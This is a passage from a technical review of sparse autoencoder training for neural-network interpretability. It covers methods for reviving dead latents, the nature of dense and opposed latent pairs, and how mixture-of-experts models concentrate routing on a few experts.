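The program then sets the latent's decoder direction to $u$, its encoder direction to $0.1u$ and its encoder bias to zero. It stops resetting latents after 80% of training, which leaves the last latents it reset some time to train.

If the error is roughly perpendicular to the reconstruction, the new latent's pre-activation on that input is about a tenth of the length of the error. When the latent fires there, it restores about a tenth of the error, so a reset does little damage to a dictionary that otherwise works. In a TopK SAE, however, such a small value may not be among the $k$ largest, and then the latent does not fire.

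The error on a single input also gives only a rough estimate of a concept's direction. If a dictionary has no latent for Korean and none for legal citations, the error on a Korean legal citation points somewhere between the two missing directions, plus some noise. A latent reset to this error starts out overcrowded, though further training may turn it towards one of the two concepts. Giving badly reconstructed inputs a higher chance of being sampled finds larger gaps in the dictionary, but it may also select unusual inputs that contain several missing concepts. Bangachev and colleagues instead sample inputs uniformly.

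### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed a method that leaves a dead latent's weights in place and sends a gradient to them through a different activation function. As *A note on ghost grads* explains, the method computes an extra set of activations for the dead latents only, with an exponential in place of ReLU, and trains them to output the error:

$$z^{\text{ghost}} = \exp\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = \big\|c\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z^{\text{ghost}}-(x-\hat{x})\big\|^2.$$

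The factor $c$ rescales the output of the dead latents. The slope of an exponential is never zero, so every dead latent gets some gradient, however negative its pre-activation. Several implementations mistakenly added the decoder bias to the ghost output, although $\hat{x}$ already contains it.

The gradient can still be too small to matter. The slope of $e^a$ is 0.37 at a pre-activation of $-1$ but only about 0.00005 at $-10$. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients failed to revive latents that a mean offset had pushed far below zero. In their ReLU SAEs, ghost gradients did help somewhat with latents that died during training under a strong L1 penalty.

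Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) reported that ghost gradients were a big improvement in one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. The team had also found a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so that all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so some of the benefit may have come from giving all latents a better start rather than from reviving dead ones. The team wrote that it did not understand well when or why the method helps, and according to a notice on the page, its views changed again in March 2024.

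The same update adds detail to the idea that the ultra-low-frequency latents in Nanda's replication were still dying. Anthropic found that these latents' encoder weights lie almost entirely on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts a bias before encoding, which turns these neurons into a nearly constant input. Weights of the right sign on a constant input act like a negative bias. Anthropic suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. If so, a dying latent mainly lacks such a direction, which the leftover error is supposed to supply.

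### AuxK

Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They also cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. With two changes, they reduced the dead share to 7% (about 1.1 million latents) in an SAE with 16 million latents. One change was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent detects the same direction it writes. The other was AuxK, an auxiliary loss that has since become standard.

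AuxK gives the dead latents a separate top-$k$ contest. Let $e = x-\hat{x}$ be the error of the main reconstruction. Among the latents currently on the dead list, the method keeps the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest pre-activations, sets the rest to zero and decodes the result $z^{\text{aux}}$ with the usual decoder:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z^{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2.$$

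The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) use typical settings, with $k_{\text{aux}} = 256$ and $\alpha = 1/32$. Their training code treats $e$ as a fixed target. Otherwise the extra term could also train the live latents to leave errors that are easier for the dead ones to fit.

The gradients show what AuxK pulls a latent towards. For a selected dead latent with decoder direction $d_j$ and a positive activation $z_j$, gradient descent moves the two directions by amounts proportional to

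$$\Delta d_j \propto z_j\,(e-\hat{e}), \qquad \Delta w_j \propto \big(d_j\cdot(e-\hat{e})\big)\,(x-b_{\text{pre}}).$$

The decoder turns towards the error that remains after subtracting the contributions of the live latents and the other selected dead latents. The encoder turns towards inputs on which this error points along $d_j$. Resampling copies the error on one input, whereas AuxK averages over many, so an error that recurs across inputs pulls the latent in a consistent direction and one-off noise should partly cancel.

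Once the latent fires in the main reconstruction, it leaves the dead list and only the ordinary loss trains it. AuxK therefore affects the latent's direction when it revives more than its final direction.

Several SAE designs have adapted the loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses it for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output, with dead latents from all layers competing in a single selection. *SoftSAE* (2026) applies it to underused latents, with the stated aim of balancing use of the dictionary, which goes further than reviving latents that never fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted it to Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries consist of nested parts that must each reconstruct the input. On their artificial data, this version left fewer dead latents than the standard loss and produced a better SAE.

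### Which latents recover

AuxK works far better on some models than on others. On a middle layer of ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK, while with it the share levelled off at about 25%. To find out what limits the recovery, they trained SAEs on artificial activations with an adjustable $\gamma$, the size of the mean offset relative to the variation between tokens. They separately tracked latents whose pre-activations were always negative and latents that passed ReLU but never reached the top $k$.

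At $\gamma = 20$, the latents that were dead because other latents kept them out of the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK. Early in training, the latents best aligned with the mean fire on every token and learn to write the mean by increasing their activations. Once they reconstruct it, their activations shrink again, which lowers the threshold for entering the top $k$ and lets the other latents in.

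Latents with permanently negative pre-activations have to wait for the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. The encoder receives $x-b_{\text{pre}}$, so the constant part of the pre-activation is

$$w_i\cdot(\mu-b_{\text{pre}}),$$

and it disappears only as the bias approaches the mean $\mu$. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents stayed dead for the whole run. With a trainable bias they revived slowly, and a few were still dead after 2 million steps.

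The death formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much of the mean the bias has to learn. If the bias has learned a fraction $q$ of the mean, the effective ratio falls to $(1-q)\gamma$. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias had learned about 90% of the mean after 2 million steps. This gives an effective ratio of 2, which lowers the predicted share of latents stuck below zero since initialisation from about 42% to 2%. At $\gamma = 30$ and above, the bias had learned only 50 to 70%. If we assume 60% at $\gamma = 30$, the effective ratio is 12 and the predicted share falls only from about 44% to 36%.

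The bias learns slowly for two reasons. An encoder weight's gradient is multiplied by the input value, so on a dimension with a large offset, a small change in the weight has a large effect. A bias is added directly, without this multiplier. The latents therefore learn to represent the mean long before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except the bias, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

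Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. The AlphaFold3 activations and the ESM3 layer with the same $\gamma$ started with the same share of dead latents, but the AlphaFold3 mean is 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, while the share on the ESM3 layer had fallen to 83%.

AuxK did not speed up the learning of the bias in any of these experiments. Its ReLU blocks the gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, including those that stay dead until the bias is learned. AuxK helped by preventing new deaths. As the activations of the mean-writing latents shrink, some live latents drop below zero and get stuck there. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at $\gamma = 30$ almost all of them. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents that were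 positive but not selected by top-$k$ fell by 79 percentage points, while the share stuck below zero rose by 76. AuxK gives the positive but unselected latents a gradient that helps them stay above zero, and up to about $\gamma = 20$ it prevented nearly all of the new deaths.

At $\gamma = 30$, AuxK prevented almost no deaths, and most of the latents below zero had been there since initialisation. Latents can still recover at high $\gamma$. In one artificial run at $\gamma = 40$, the dead count with AuxK eventually dropped to a low level, but only after about 800,000 steps.

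Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, tried to remove this blind spot. In the auxiliary loss only, they replaced ReLU with a leaky version:

$$\phi(a) = \begin{cases} a & a \ge 0 \\ 0.01\,a & a < 0. \end{cases}$$

They first tried the raw pre-activations, but the large negative values made the auxiliary output 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was meant to fit. They also considered softplus, a smooth form of ReLU, but it equals about 0.69 at zero, so thousands of latents near the threshold would each add a small constant to the output. The leaky slope keeps negative contributions small while letting some gradient through.

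On artificial data, the leaky version gave nonzero gradients to latents that ReLU had cut off. Such a gradient raises a latent's pre-activation only if $d_j\cdot(e-\hat{e})$ is positive, meaning that the decoder direction already points partly along the remaining error. If the product is negative, the gradient lowers the pre-activation further. The test therefore does not show how many latents the leaky version revives.

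Yao and colleagues got a clearer result by improving the starting weights. When they trained an SAE from scratch with a strong extra loss that aligned phrases with image regions, 41% of its 8,192 latents died despite a load-balancing loss. Adding a first stage of training on reconstruction alone reduced the share that died in the second stage to 24% when the first stage lasted 2,000 steps, and to 1.7% when it lasted 6,000.

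### Setting the biases and activations in advance

A different approach is to choose the biases so that every latent can fire from the first step. Simon and colleagues mention a method from Anthropic's January 2025 update, which starts each encoder bias at a value that makes the latent fire at a target rate. For a ReLU SAE with $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero, the bias that gives a rate $p$ is minus the value that $w_i\cdot x$ exceeds on a fraction $p$ of tokens. If $w_i\cdot x$ is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $s_i$, this is

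$$b_{\text{enc},i} = -\,w_i\cdot\mu-\Phi^{-1}(1-p)\,s_i.$$

The first term cancels the mean offset, and the second sets the latent's initial firing rate. The latent's direction is still random, and its firing rate can change during training. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its pre-activation is also among the $k$ largest, so a latent that passes the ReLU on a fraction $p$ of tokens may be active on fewer.

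Mean-centring removes the offset for all latents at once. Subtracting $\mu$ from the activations has the same effect as starting $b_{\text{pre}}$ at $\mu$, and adds no computation when the SAE runs. Bricken and colleagues started the bias at the mean, but later Anthropic releases dropped the step. Gao and colleagues kept it, remarking only that it helps training. Simon and colleagues later found that mean-centring, without any auxiliary loss, reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2, where few latents died anyway.

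The choice of centre turned out to be important. In 4 of the 19 models in the study, a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors pulled the arithmetic mean far away from the typical token. Centring one layer of ModernBERT-Large on the arithmetic mean *raised* the dead share at initialisation from 34.5% to 88.3%. Centring it on the geometric median brought the share to zero. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data,

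$$m = \arg\min_m \sum_t \|x_t-m\|,$$

and because the distances are not squared, a few extreme tokens have much less influence on it.

Centring can also produce a low dead count that is misleading because the SAE is far less sparse than intended. With JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, no latents were dead after centring, but more than 640 were active per token instead of the target of 64.

Evo1 needs more than centring in a TopK SAE too, since nearly all of its variance lies along a few directions. Whitening expresses each activation in terms of the principal components $v_j$, the perpendicular directions that account for successively less variance, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$:

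$$x'_j = \frac{v_j\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}.$$

At initialisation, this brought the share of dead latents to zero on every model that Simon and colleagues tried. Rescaling each original dimension separately is not enough, because it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place. On Evo1, it only reduced the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%.

Unlike centring, whitening changes what the SAE has to learn. The reconstruction loss becomes

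$$\sum_j \frac{\big(v_j\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)^2}{\lambda_j},$$

so an error along a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts a thousand times as much. Simon and colleagues cite separate work in which this improved the quality of the latents, but they caution that the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth separating. A partial version can limit the distortion. On Evo1, replacing each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{0.4}$ was already enough to leave no latents dead.

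Another option, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the latents within the directions of highest variance, without changing the data or the loss. On Evo1, it left few latents dead only when restricted to the top one or two components. All 8,192 latents then start along a single line or within a single plane. Nearly all of them are alive, but the dictionary has almost no variety.

### Whether revived latents mean anything

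The best evidence that rescuing latents improves a dictionary comes from the centring results in the previous section. A centred SAE on ESM3 detected more biological concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents. A concept counted as detected if a single latent predicted it with an $F_1$ score above 0.7; $F_1$ penalises both false alarms and misses. On artificial data, centring brought the latents much closer to the true features.

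These gains level off as the dictionary grows. Doubling the centred SAEs from 4,096 to 8,192 latents raised the number of concepts they detected only from 121 to 127. But the list contained just 187 concepts, many of which may be hard for any single latent to capture, so the latents that match none of them may well represent something outside the list. More importantly, most latents in a centred SAE were alive from the start and trained on the ordinary reconstruction loss, so their quality is weak evidence about the quality of latents that first learned to fit leftover error.

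A low dead count is also compatible with a poor dictionary. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained two kinds of SAE on the language model Qwen3-8B, both with 65,536 latents and AuxK. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's pre-activation is a dot product, so it grows with the length of the activation vector as well as with how well the direction matches. But the next part of the model normalises the vector before reading it, which discards most of the information about its length. Naihin and Stambler therefore replaced the dot product with

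$$s_i(x) = e^{b_i}\,\|x\|^{a_i}\cos(x,w_i)+b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where $x$ is the activation after centring. With $a_i = 1$ this is the ordinary score up to a scale factor, and with $a_i = 0$ length has no effect. Training was free to choose $a_i$ and settled on an average of about 0.08.

| Measure | Ordinary score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.771 |
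| Latents that a language model judged interpretable | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent, averaged over eight tasks | 0.667 | 0.813 |

The last row reports sparse probing, which measures how well one latent can predict a human label such as the language of a text. The cosine SAE did better by 14.6 percentage points, although the two SAEs had similar dead counts, reconstruction quality and shares of interpretable latents. A typical latent was equally easy to describe in both, but the ordinary SAE more often had no good latent for the concepts in the tasks.

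Many of the ordinary SAE's latents seem to track vector length. Naihin and Stambler matched 8,661 latents between the two SAEs by their decoder directions and the tokens on which they fired. The ordinary SAE had 55,789 other live latents, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When they restricted both SAEs to the matched latents, the gap in one pair of runs shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. Most of the gap therefore came from latents that the ordinary SAE had not learned.

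AuxK might have kept some of these length-tracking latents alive. Without AuxK, 82.8% of latents were dead in a smaller ordinary SAE on the same layer, so AuxK must account for a large share of the live ones. It also fits squared error, which tends to be greatest on long vectors. But the cosine SAE used AuxK too and learned far more useful latents. Naihin and Stambler also reweighted the ordinary loss to even out the gradients from long and short vectors, which closed less than 7% of the gap. They attribute the gap to the selection step instead, because the dot product favours latents that respond to length.

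The gap also varied with the model and task. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and the ordinary SAE did better at detecting sentiment. The cosine score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use a different kind of normalisation. Length-tracking latents may carry information that the eight tasks do not test.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, come closer to testing the revived latents themselves. They trained SAEs on text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole passages, and used the active latents to match medical questions with relevant documents. AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with 64 of 9,216 latents active, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128 active.

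The additional live latents did not improve retrieval in any of the comparisons. Performance was about the same on the training dataset. On five other datasets, it was lower in three of ten comparisons and about the same in the rest. The largest drop was on questions about medical sciences, where the ranking score fell from 39.6 to 33.1. One possible reason is that the number of active latents stayed fixed, so whenever a revived latent fired, it replaced another. If the revived latent had learned errors specific to the training documents, this would not lower performance on the training dataset but could lower it on others. Retrieval is an indirect test, however, since a latent can be easy to interpret without helping to rank documents.

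It is therefore unclear whether latents trained on leftover error are less interpretable than the rest. Ayonrinde plausibly suspects that many revived latents remain poorly used, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka result shows that an auxiliary loss can reduce the number of dead latents and improve the dictionary at the same time. These experiments all compare whole dictionaries, which mix revived latents with latents that never died. A direct test would record when each latent revives and later compare its interpretability score with those of latents from the same SAE that never died. The two groups would need similar firing frequencies, because revived latents may represent rarer features.

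## Dense units, which are active on much of the data

Dense latents, at the opposite extreme from dead ones, fire on more than 10% of tokens. They may be mistakes of training or accurately reflect information that the model represents in much of the text.

Some latents are dense because the SAE is set to have many latents active at once. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with almost that many active latents can reconstruct them well by learning only the directions along which the activations vary most. Dense latents were common in their SAEs with 512 active latents, which seemed noticeably less interpretable. SAEs with far fewer active latents also have some dense ones, and researchers disagree about what those are.

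### Opposed pairs of latents

Gao and colleagues trained several SAEs in different ways on the same GPT-2 layer and found that the same few latents recurred among the densest. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in the context. Another was active on about 35% and fired more strongly earlier in the context. A third responded to the first token but also fired weakly on many others for no apparent reason. A fourth, active on about 20% of tokens, responded to repetitive text such as lists of dates.

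Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found two with nearly opposite decoder directions. The first-token latent and the repetition latent always seemed to have such an opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that training had failed to find a good solution, so that one latent in each pair is wasted on correcting the other. If one latent writes $z\,d$ and the other writes $-z'd$, their sum is $(z-z')\,d$, so the second can cancel the first when the first fires by mistake.

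Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then zeroed the part of every activation in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents either, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

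This is good evidence that the cause lies in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, a large mean offset in the activations makes some latents fire on every token, and removing the dense subspace would remove that offset too. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose decoder directions align with the SAE's bias, which supplies a constant part of the reconstruction. The control also matched the number of latents but not the variance removed, so removing any high-variance subspace might have had the same effect.

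Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces of dense latents in SAEs trained separately on each layer of Gemma 2 2B. These subspaces overlapped heavily within the first five layers and within layers 10 to 22, whereas the subspaces of randomly chosen non-dense latents were almost perpendicular from one layer to the next. This is some evidence that dense latents are not random failures of optimisation, which would be unlikely to recur in the same directions.

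The pairs turned out to be very common. To measure them, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos\!\big(w_i, w_j\big)\,\cos\!\big(d_i, d_j\big),$$

where $w$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if some other latent has both directions nearly reversed. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the authors checked that this did not happen. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

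If two latents have opposite encoder directions, it seems more likely that each covers one end of the same axis than that one mainly cancels the other. To cancel a mistaken activation, the second latent has to fire on the same token as the first. But whatever raises one pre-activation lowers the other, so the two can fire together only in a limited range around the middle of that axis.

### Why one signal takes two latents

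Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that such a pair can be the best possible solution. Suppose the activations vary along one direction, and let $x$ be the position along it. The SAE reconstructs $x$ from a bias $b$ and some latents, whose values cannot be negative. A value above $b$ needs a latent that points up, with activation $x-b$. A value below $b$ needs one that points down, with activation $b-x$. If the reconstruction is perfect, the average total activation, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

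$$\mathbb{E}\,|x-b|,$$

and this is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$.

The number of latents then depends on how often $x$ takes its lowest value. If it does so on more than half of the tokens, as an ordinary sparse feature would, the median equals that lowest value, all other values lie above it, and one latent is enough. If it does so on less than half, there are values on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions, each active on at most half of the tokens. Dorrell also proved that a cluster of unusually high values does not justify a third latent.

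The proof covers an idealised SAE with a weak L1 penalty and only one varying quantity, while the pairs in Gemma came from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Still, it explains the geometry without assuming that optimisation failed. The model's own signal is dense, and the SAE splits it into two latents because latents cannot be negative. Counting dense latents can therefore overstate the number of dense signals by a factor of two. The two position latents in GPT-2, one for early tokens and one for late ones, look like two halves of a single quantity, although Gao and colleagues do not say whether their directions are opposite.

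If the rule causes the split, dropping it should merge the pairs. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that selects latents by absolute value, so that one latent can represent opposite concepts, such as positive and negative sentiment. Dorrell reports that dense pairs disappear with this kind of activation function. On toy data in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one signed latent replaced each pair of opposite latents, so the dictionary needed only half as many latents.

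Merging opposite directions into one signed latent doesn't always help. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signed version of TopK reduced reconstruction error by 30 to 40% on artificial data but increased it on activations from both real models. Two opposite directions may also belong to unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that stored four separate features as two pairs of opposite directions. A signed latent would combine each pair into one overcrowded unit.

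### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues investigated whether dense latents mean anything by examining them in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a public set of SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. They used automated tests to sort the dense latents into six classes.

Position latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, and many of them are in the early layers. A latent counts as a position latent if the absolute correlation between this distance and the activation along its decoder direction is above 0.4. One latent in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs, and inserting artificial line breaks does not change its behaviour. Position is relevant to almost every prediction (a full stop is more likely after twenty words than after two), so it makes sense for a model to represent it all the time.

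Other early latents respond to parts of speech. For many of them, whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair in layer 2, one latent fires on words with a lot of meaning, while its opposite fires on proper nouns and words like "the" and "in".

Dense latents near the end of the model are more closely related to the model's output. Some raise or lower the probability of many next tokens that begin with the same letter. One latent in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. That layer has 21 dense latents of this kind, about 20% of its dense latents.

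A larger group, 40% of the dense latents in layer 25, reads from directions that have almost no direct effect on the next token. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents from the activations, the entropy of the predictions fell, meaning that the model became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the scaling of the final normalisation step fixed. This suggests that the pair flattens the predictions by adding length in a direction that has little direct effect on the output, which makes the normalisation shrink everything else. Some other latents in the group had no noticeable effect on entropy, so a latent can belong to the group without having a known function.

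In the middle layers, some latents seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. In one document, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another document, the same latent fired on healthcare and its opposite on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suspect that the pair marks which of the current text's topics is active. They tested this by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model continued a text, then asking a language model which member of the pair the continuation matched. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in this judgement were towards the expected member.

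The judge needed to see examples from the same text. For the casino pair, it called 4% of continuations unclear with such examples and 71% with examples from other texts. A list of everything such a latent fires on would make it look overcrowded, even though it may serve the same function in every text. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the latent represents one abstract property that is hard to name.

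The sixth class consists of latents aligned with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. One pair of latents pointing in opposite directions reconstructs most of this component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. These latents have no obvious meaning, and changing the sparsity or dictionary size does not remove them or produce many more.

### Dense latents without an explanation

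More than half of the dense latents don't fit any of these classes well enough to count as explained. Sun and colleagues think some may be noisy combinations of sparse features. Their title is therefore stronger than their evidence, which shows that some dense latents track real signals and nearly all depend on a particular subspace.

Even when the subspace is real, the latents may divide it up differently from the model. Suppose two signals with directions $u$ and $v$ are present on nearly every token with strengths $a$ and $b$. The SAE has to reconstruct

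$$a\,u+b\,v,$$

and many other pairs of directions in the same plane can do this equally well. Any of these choices uses two latents per token, so the pressure to be sparse doesn't favour the right one. This may be why Sun and colleagues had trouble separating latents that track sentences from those that track paragraphs. A dense latent can mix several true signals, each of which would be easy to describe alone.

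The densest latents are the hardest to explain. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a model that drafts chest X-ray reports (*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*). One latent was active on 99.3% of samples. A language model wrote a description of it and used that description to predict when it would be active, with an $F_1$ score of 0.40, below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. The description of another latent, active on 86.8% of samples, concerned comparisons with earlier images and scored 0.67. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of latents that are active more than 90% of the time and have no apparent meaning.

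These latents are too dense to be half of a pair split at the median, since each half would fire on at most 50% of tokens. A latent that writes part of a constant offset would fire this often, but nobody has tested that explanation on the radiology SAE. Low scores were also normal in this SAE, where about 46% of all latents scored below 0.5, and Bouzid and colleagues saw no correlation between density and score. They had accidentally reversed the order of the SAE's nested groups, which seems to have made its latents slightly less interpretable overall.

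The scoring method is also badly suited to a latent that is almost always on. Knowing whether a latent with a density of 99.3% fires on a token provides only about 0.06 bits, because the answer is nearly always yes. Most of the information is in how strongly it fires. The radiology test compared samples with strong activations against samples with none, so for this latent it partly measured how well the description picked out the 0.7% of samples on which the latent was silent.

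A yes-or-no test can also score descriptions of dense latents too highly. Gao and colleagues found that one automated method explained the latents of a very dense SAE well, because a latent that fires nearly all the time is easy to predict. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a random sample may contain no tokens on which such a latent is off, so the test cannot detect a description that is too broad. They instead give a language model a latent's description and three text examples, and ask it to rank the examples from weakest to strongest activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

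Zhang and Wang used this test on more than 600 SAEs. They divided the latents of each SAE by *dominance*, the average share of the total activation that a latent contributes. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was 5.9 percentage points in BatchTopK SAEs and not significant in JumpReLU ones. The gap remained when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies, so it isn't simply an effect of density. The most dominant latents seem slightly less interpretable on average, but far from meaningless.

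Dense latents still matter to anyone who uses the dictionary. In the typical SAE in this study, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and in some SAEs they account for over 30%. A penalty that removes dense latents during training can therefore change a large part of the SAE's description of an input.

### A "standing committee" of experts

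An expert can be dense too, like the busiest one in Hou and Yurtsever's 64-expert run without balancing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that even in released models, where balancing should prevent dense experts, a few experts dominate whatever the subject of the text. They call such a group a *standing committee*.

Wang and colleagues measured the average routing weight that each expert receives, which is different from its load. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, grouped into nine domains, and recorded the routing weights at the last token of each question. For each domain, they kept the $k$ experts with the highest average weight, where $k$ is the number of experts the model selects per token. They compared pairs of domains by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at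 least one.

| Model | Routed experts selected | Shared experts | Average overlap between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0 | 0.867 |

Two sets of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 0.78, so two domains in OLMoE typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share one on average.

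The committee is a smaller group, chosen from the experts that are in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains. One of these candidates joins the committee if no other candidate has both a better average rank and a more consistent one. The committees contain one to five experts and receive up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse routing naturally produces a hierarchy, with a core of generalists surrounded by other experts, and that losses that encourage equal use may work against this hierarchy and make training less efficient.

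The 70.5% figure is only slightly higher than equal weighting could produce. It comes from a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with four experts in the committee, and the model selects six experts for each token. If those six always included the committee and had equal weights, the committee would receive 66.7% of the weight. Similarly, OLMoE has an average Gini coefficient of 0.896, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1 (one expert has everything), but a layer that always divided its weight equally among the same 8 of 64 experts would have a coefficient of $1-8/64=0.875$. The main finding is therefore that the router selects the same experts on question after question, with fairly even weights among them.

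This repetition may arise because the researchers looked at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way whether they are about chemistry or law, and the model has to produce its answer at the last token. An expert that handles the ends of questions would then appear in every domain, even if the chemistry and law earlier in the prompts went to different experts. Such an expert need not carry a heavy load overall. The last token is 1% of a 100-token prompt, while an expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite would process about 9.4% of tokens if the load were equal. The same six experts could therefore process the last token of every question and still have most of their equal share left for other text.

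### Testing the committee on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 samples in ten languages from C4, a collection of web pages. These samples do not end in a fixed phrase, so they help distinguish a general core of experts from a group of experts for answering questions. They ran this second analysis only on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and grouped the samples by language instead of subject.

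They again found committees, with one to four experts and between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. An expert counted as a member only if it was in the top six in all four language groups, so some experts do seem to be useful across languages. But the committees for web text and for questions had mostly different members. They had none in common in 6 of the 14 layers with published results, and exactly one in the other 8. Of the 32 committee places for questions in these layers, only 8 were filled by experts that were also on the web text committee. That is well above the one or so expected by chance, but far too few for a fixed group that does the same work on all inputs. These counts somewhat understate the overlap, because an expert can be outside the committee and still be in the top $k$.

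The committees also changed when Wang and colleagues varied the number of experts that OLMoE selects. Only 39% of the original members remained when the model selected six experts per token instead of eight, and 17% remained when it selected four. A stable core should keep more of its members when the model selects fewer experts.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees matter by disabling them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one, while the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. The committee in the middle layer consists of only one expert. All three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model seems to have broken down more generally instead of losing one particular skill. Disabling other experts with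 similar weights might have been just as harmful, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

They also suggest that committees handle grammar and the framing of questions, since words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" often activate committee experts. Committees would then resemble the dense latents for position and parts of speech, which also track things that matter in most text. But they counted a word only if it activated an expert repeatedly in at least three domains. Specialist words such as chemical symbols seldom appear in three domains, so this rule would miss most of them even if they activated the committee.

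### Whether balancing works against a core

The developers of all three models trained them with an auxiliary loss that penalises uneven use of experts. For Qwen3, the loss compares use over a large global batch, which allows experts to specialise. The committees appeared despite balancing, or in a way that balancing permits. The study includes no models trained without such a loss, so it cannot show that the losses suppress a larger core or that a larger core would be better.

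Experts can have equal loads but very unequal weights. Imagine a layer with four experts, A, B, C and D, that selects two for each token. Half of the tokens go to A and C, and the other half to B and D, so the load is perfectly balanced at 50% each. If A and B always receive a weight of 0.9 and C and D a weight of 0.1, the average weight over all tokens is 0.45 for A and B but only 0.05 for C and D. The usual auxiliary loss does not prevent this. It adds up each expert's load multiplied by its average routing probability, and when the loads are equal, the sum is the same however the probabilities are divided.

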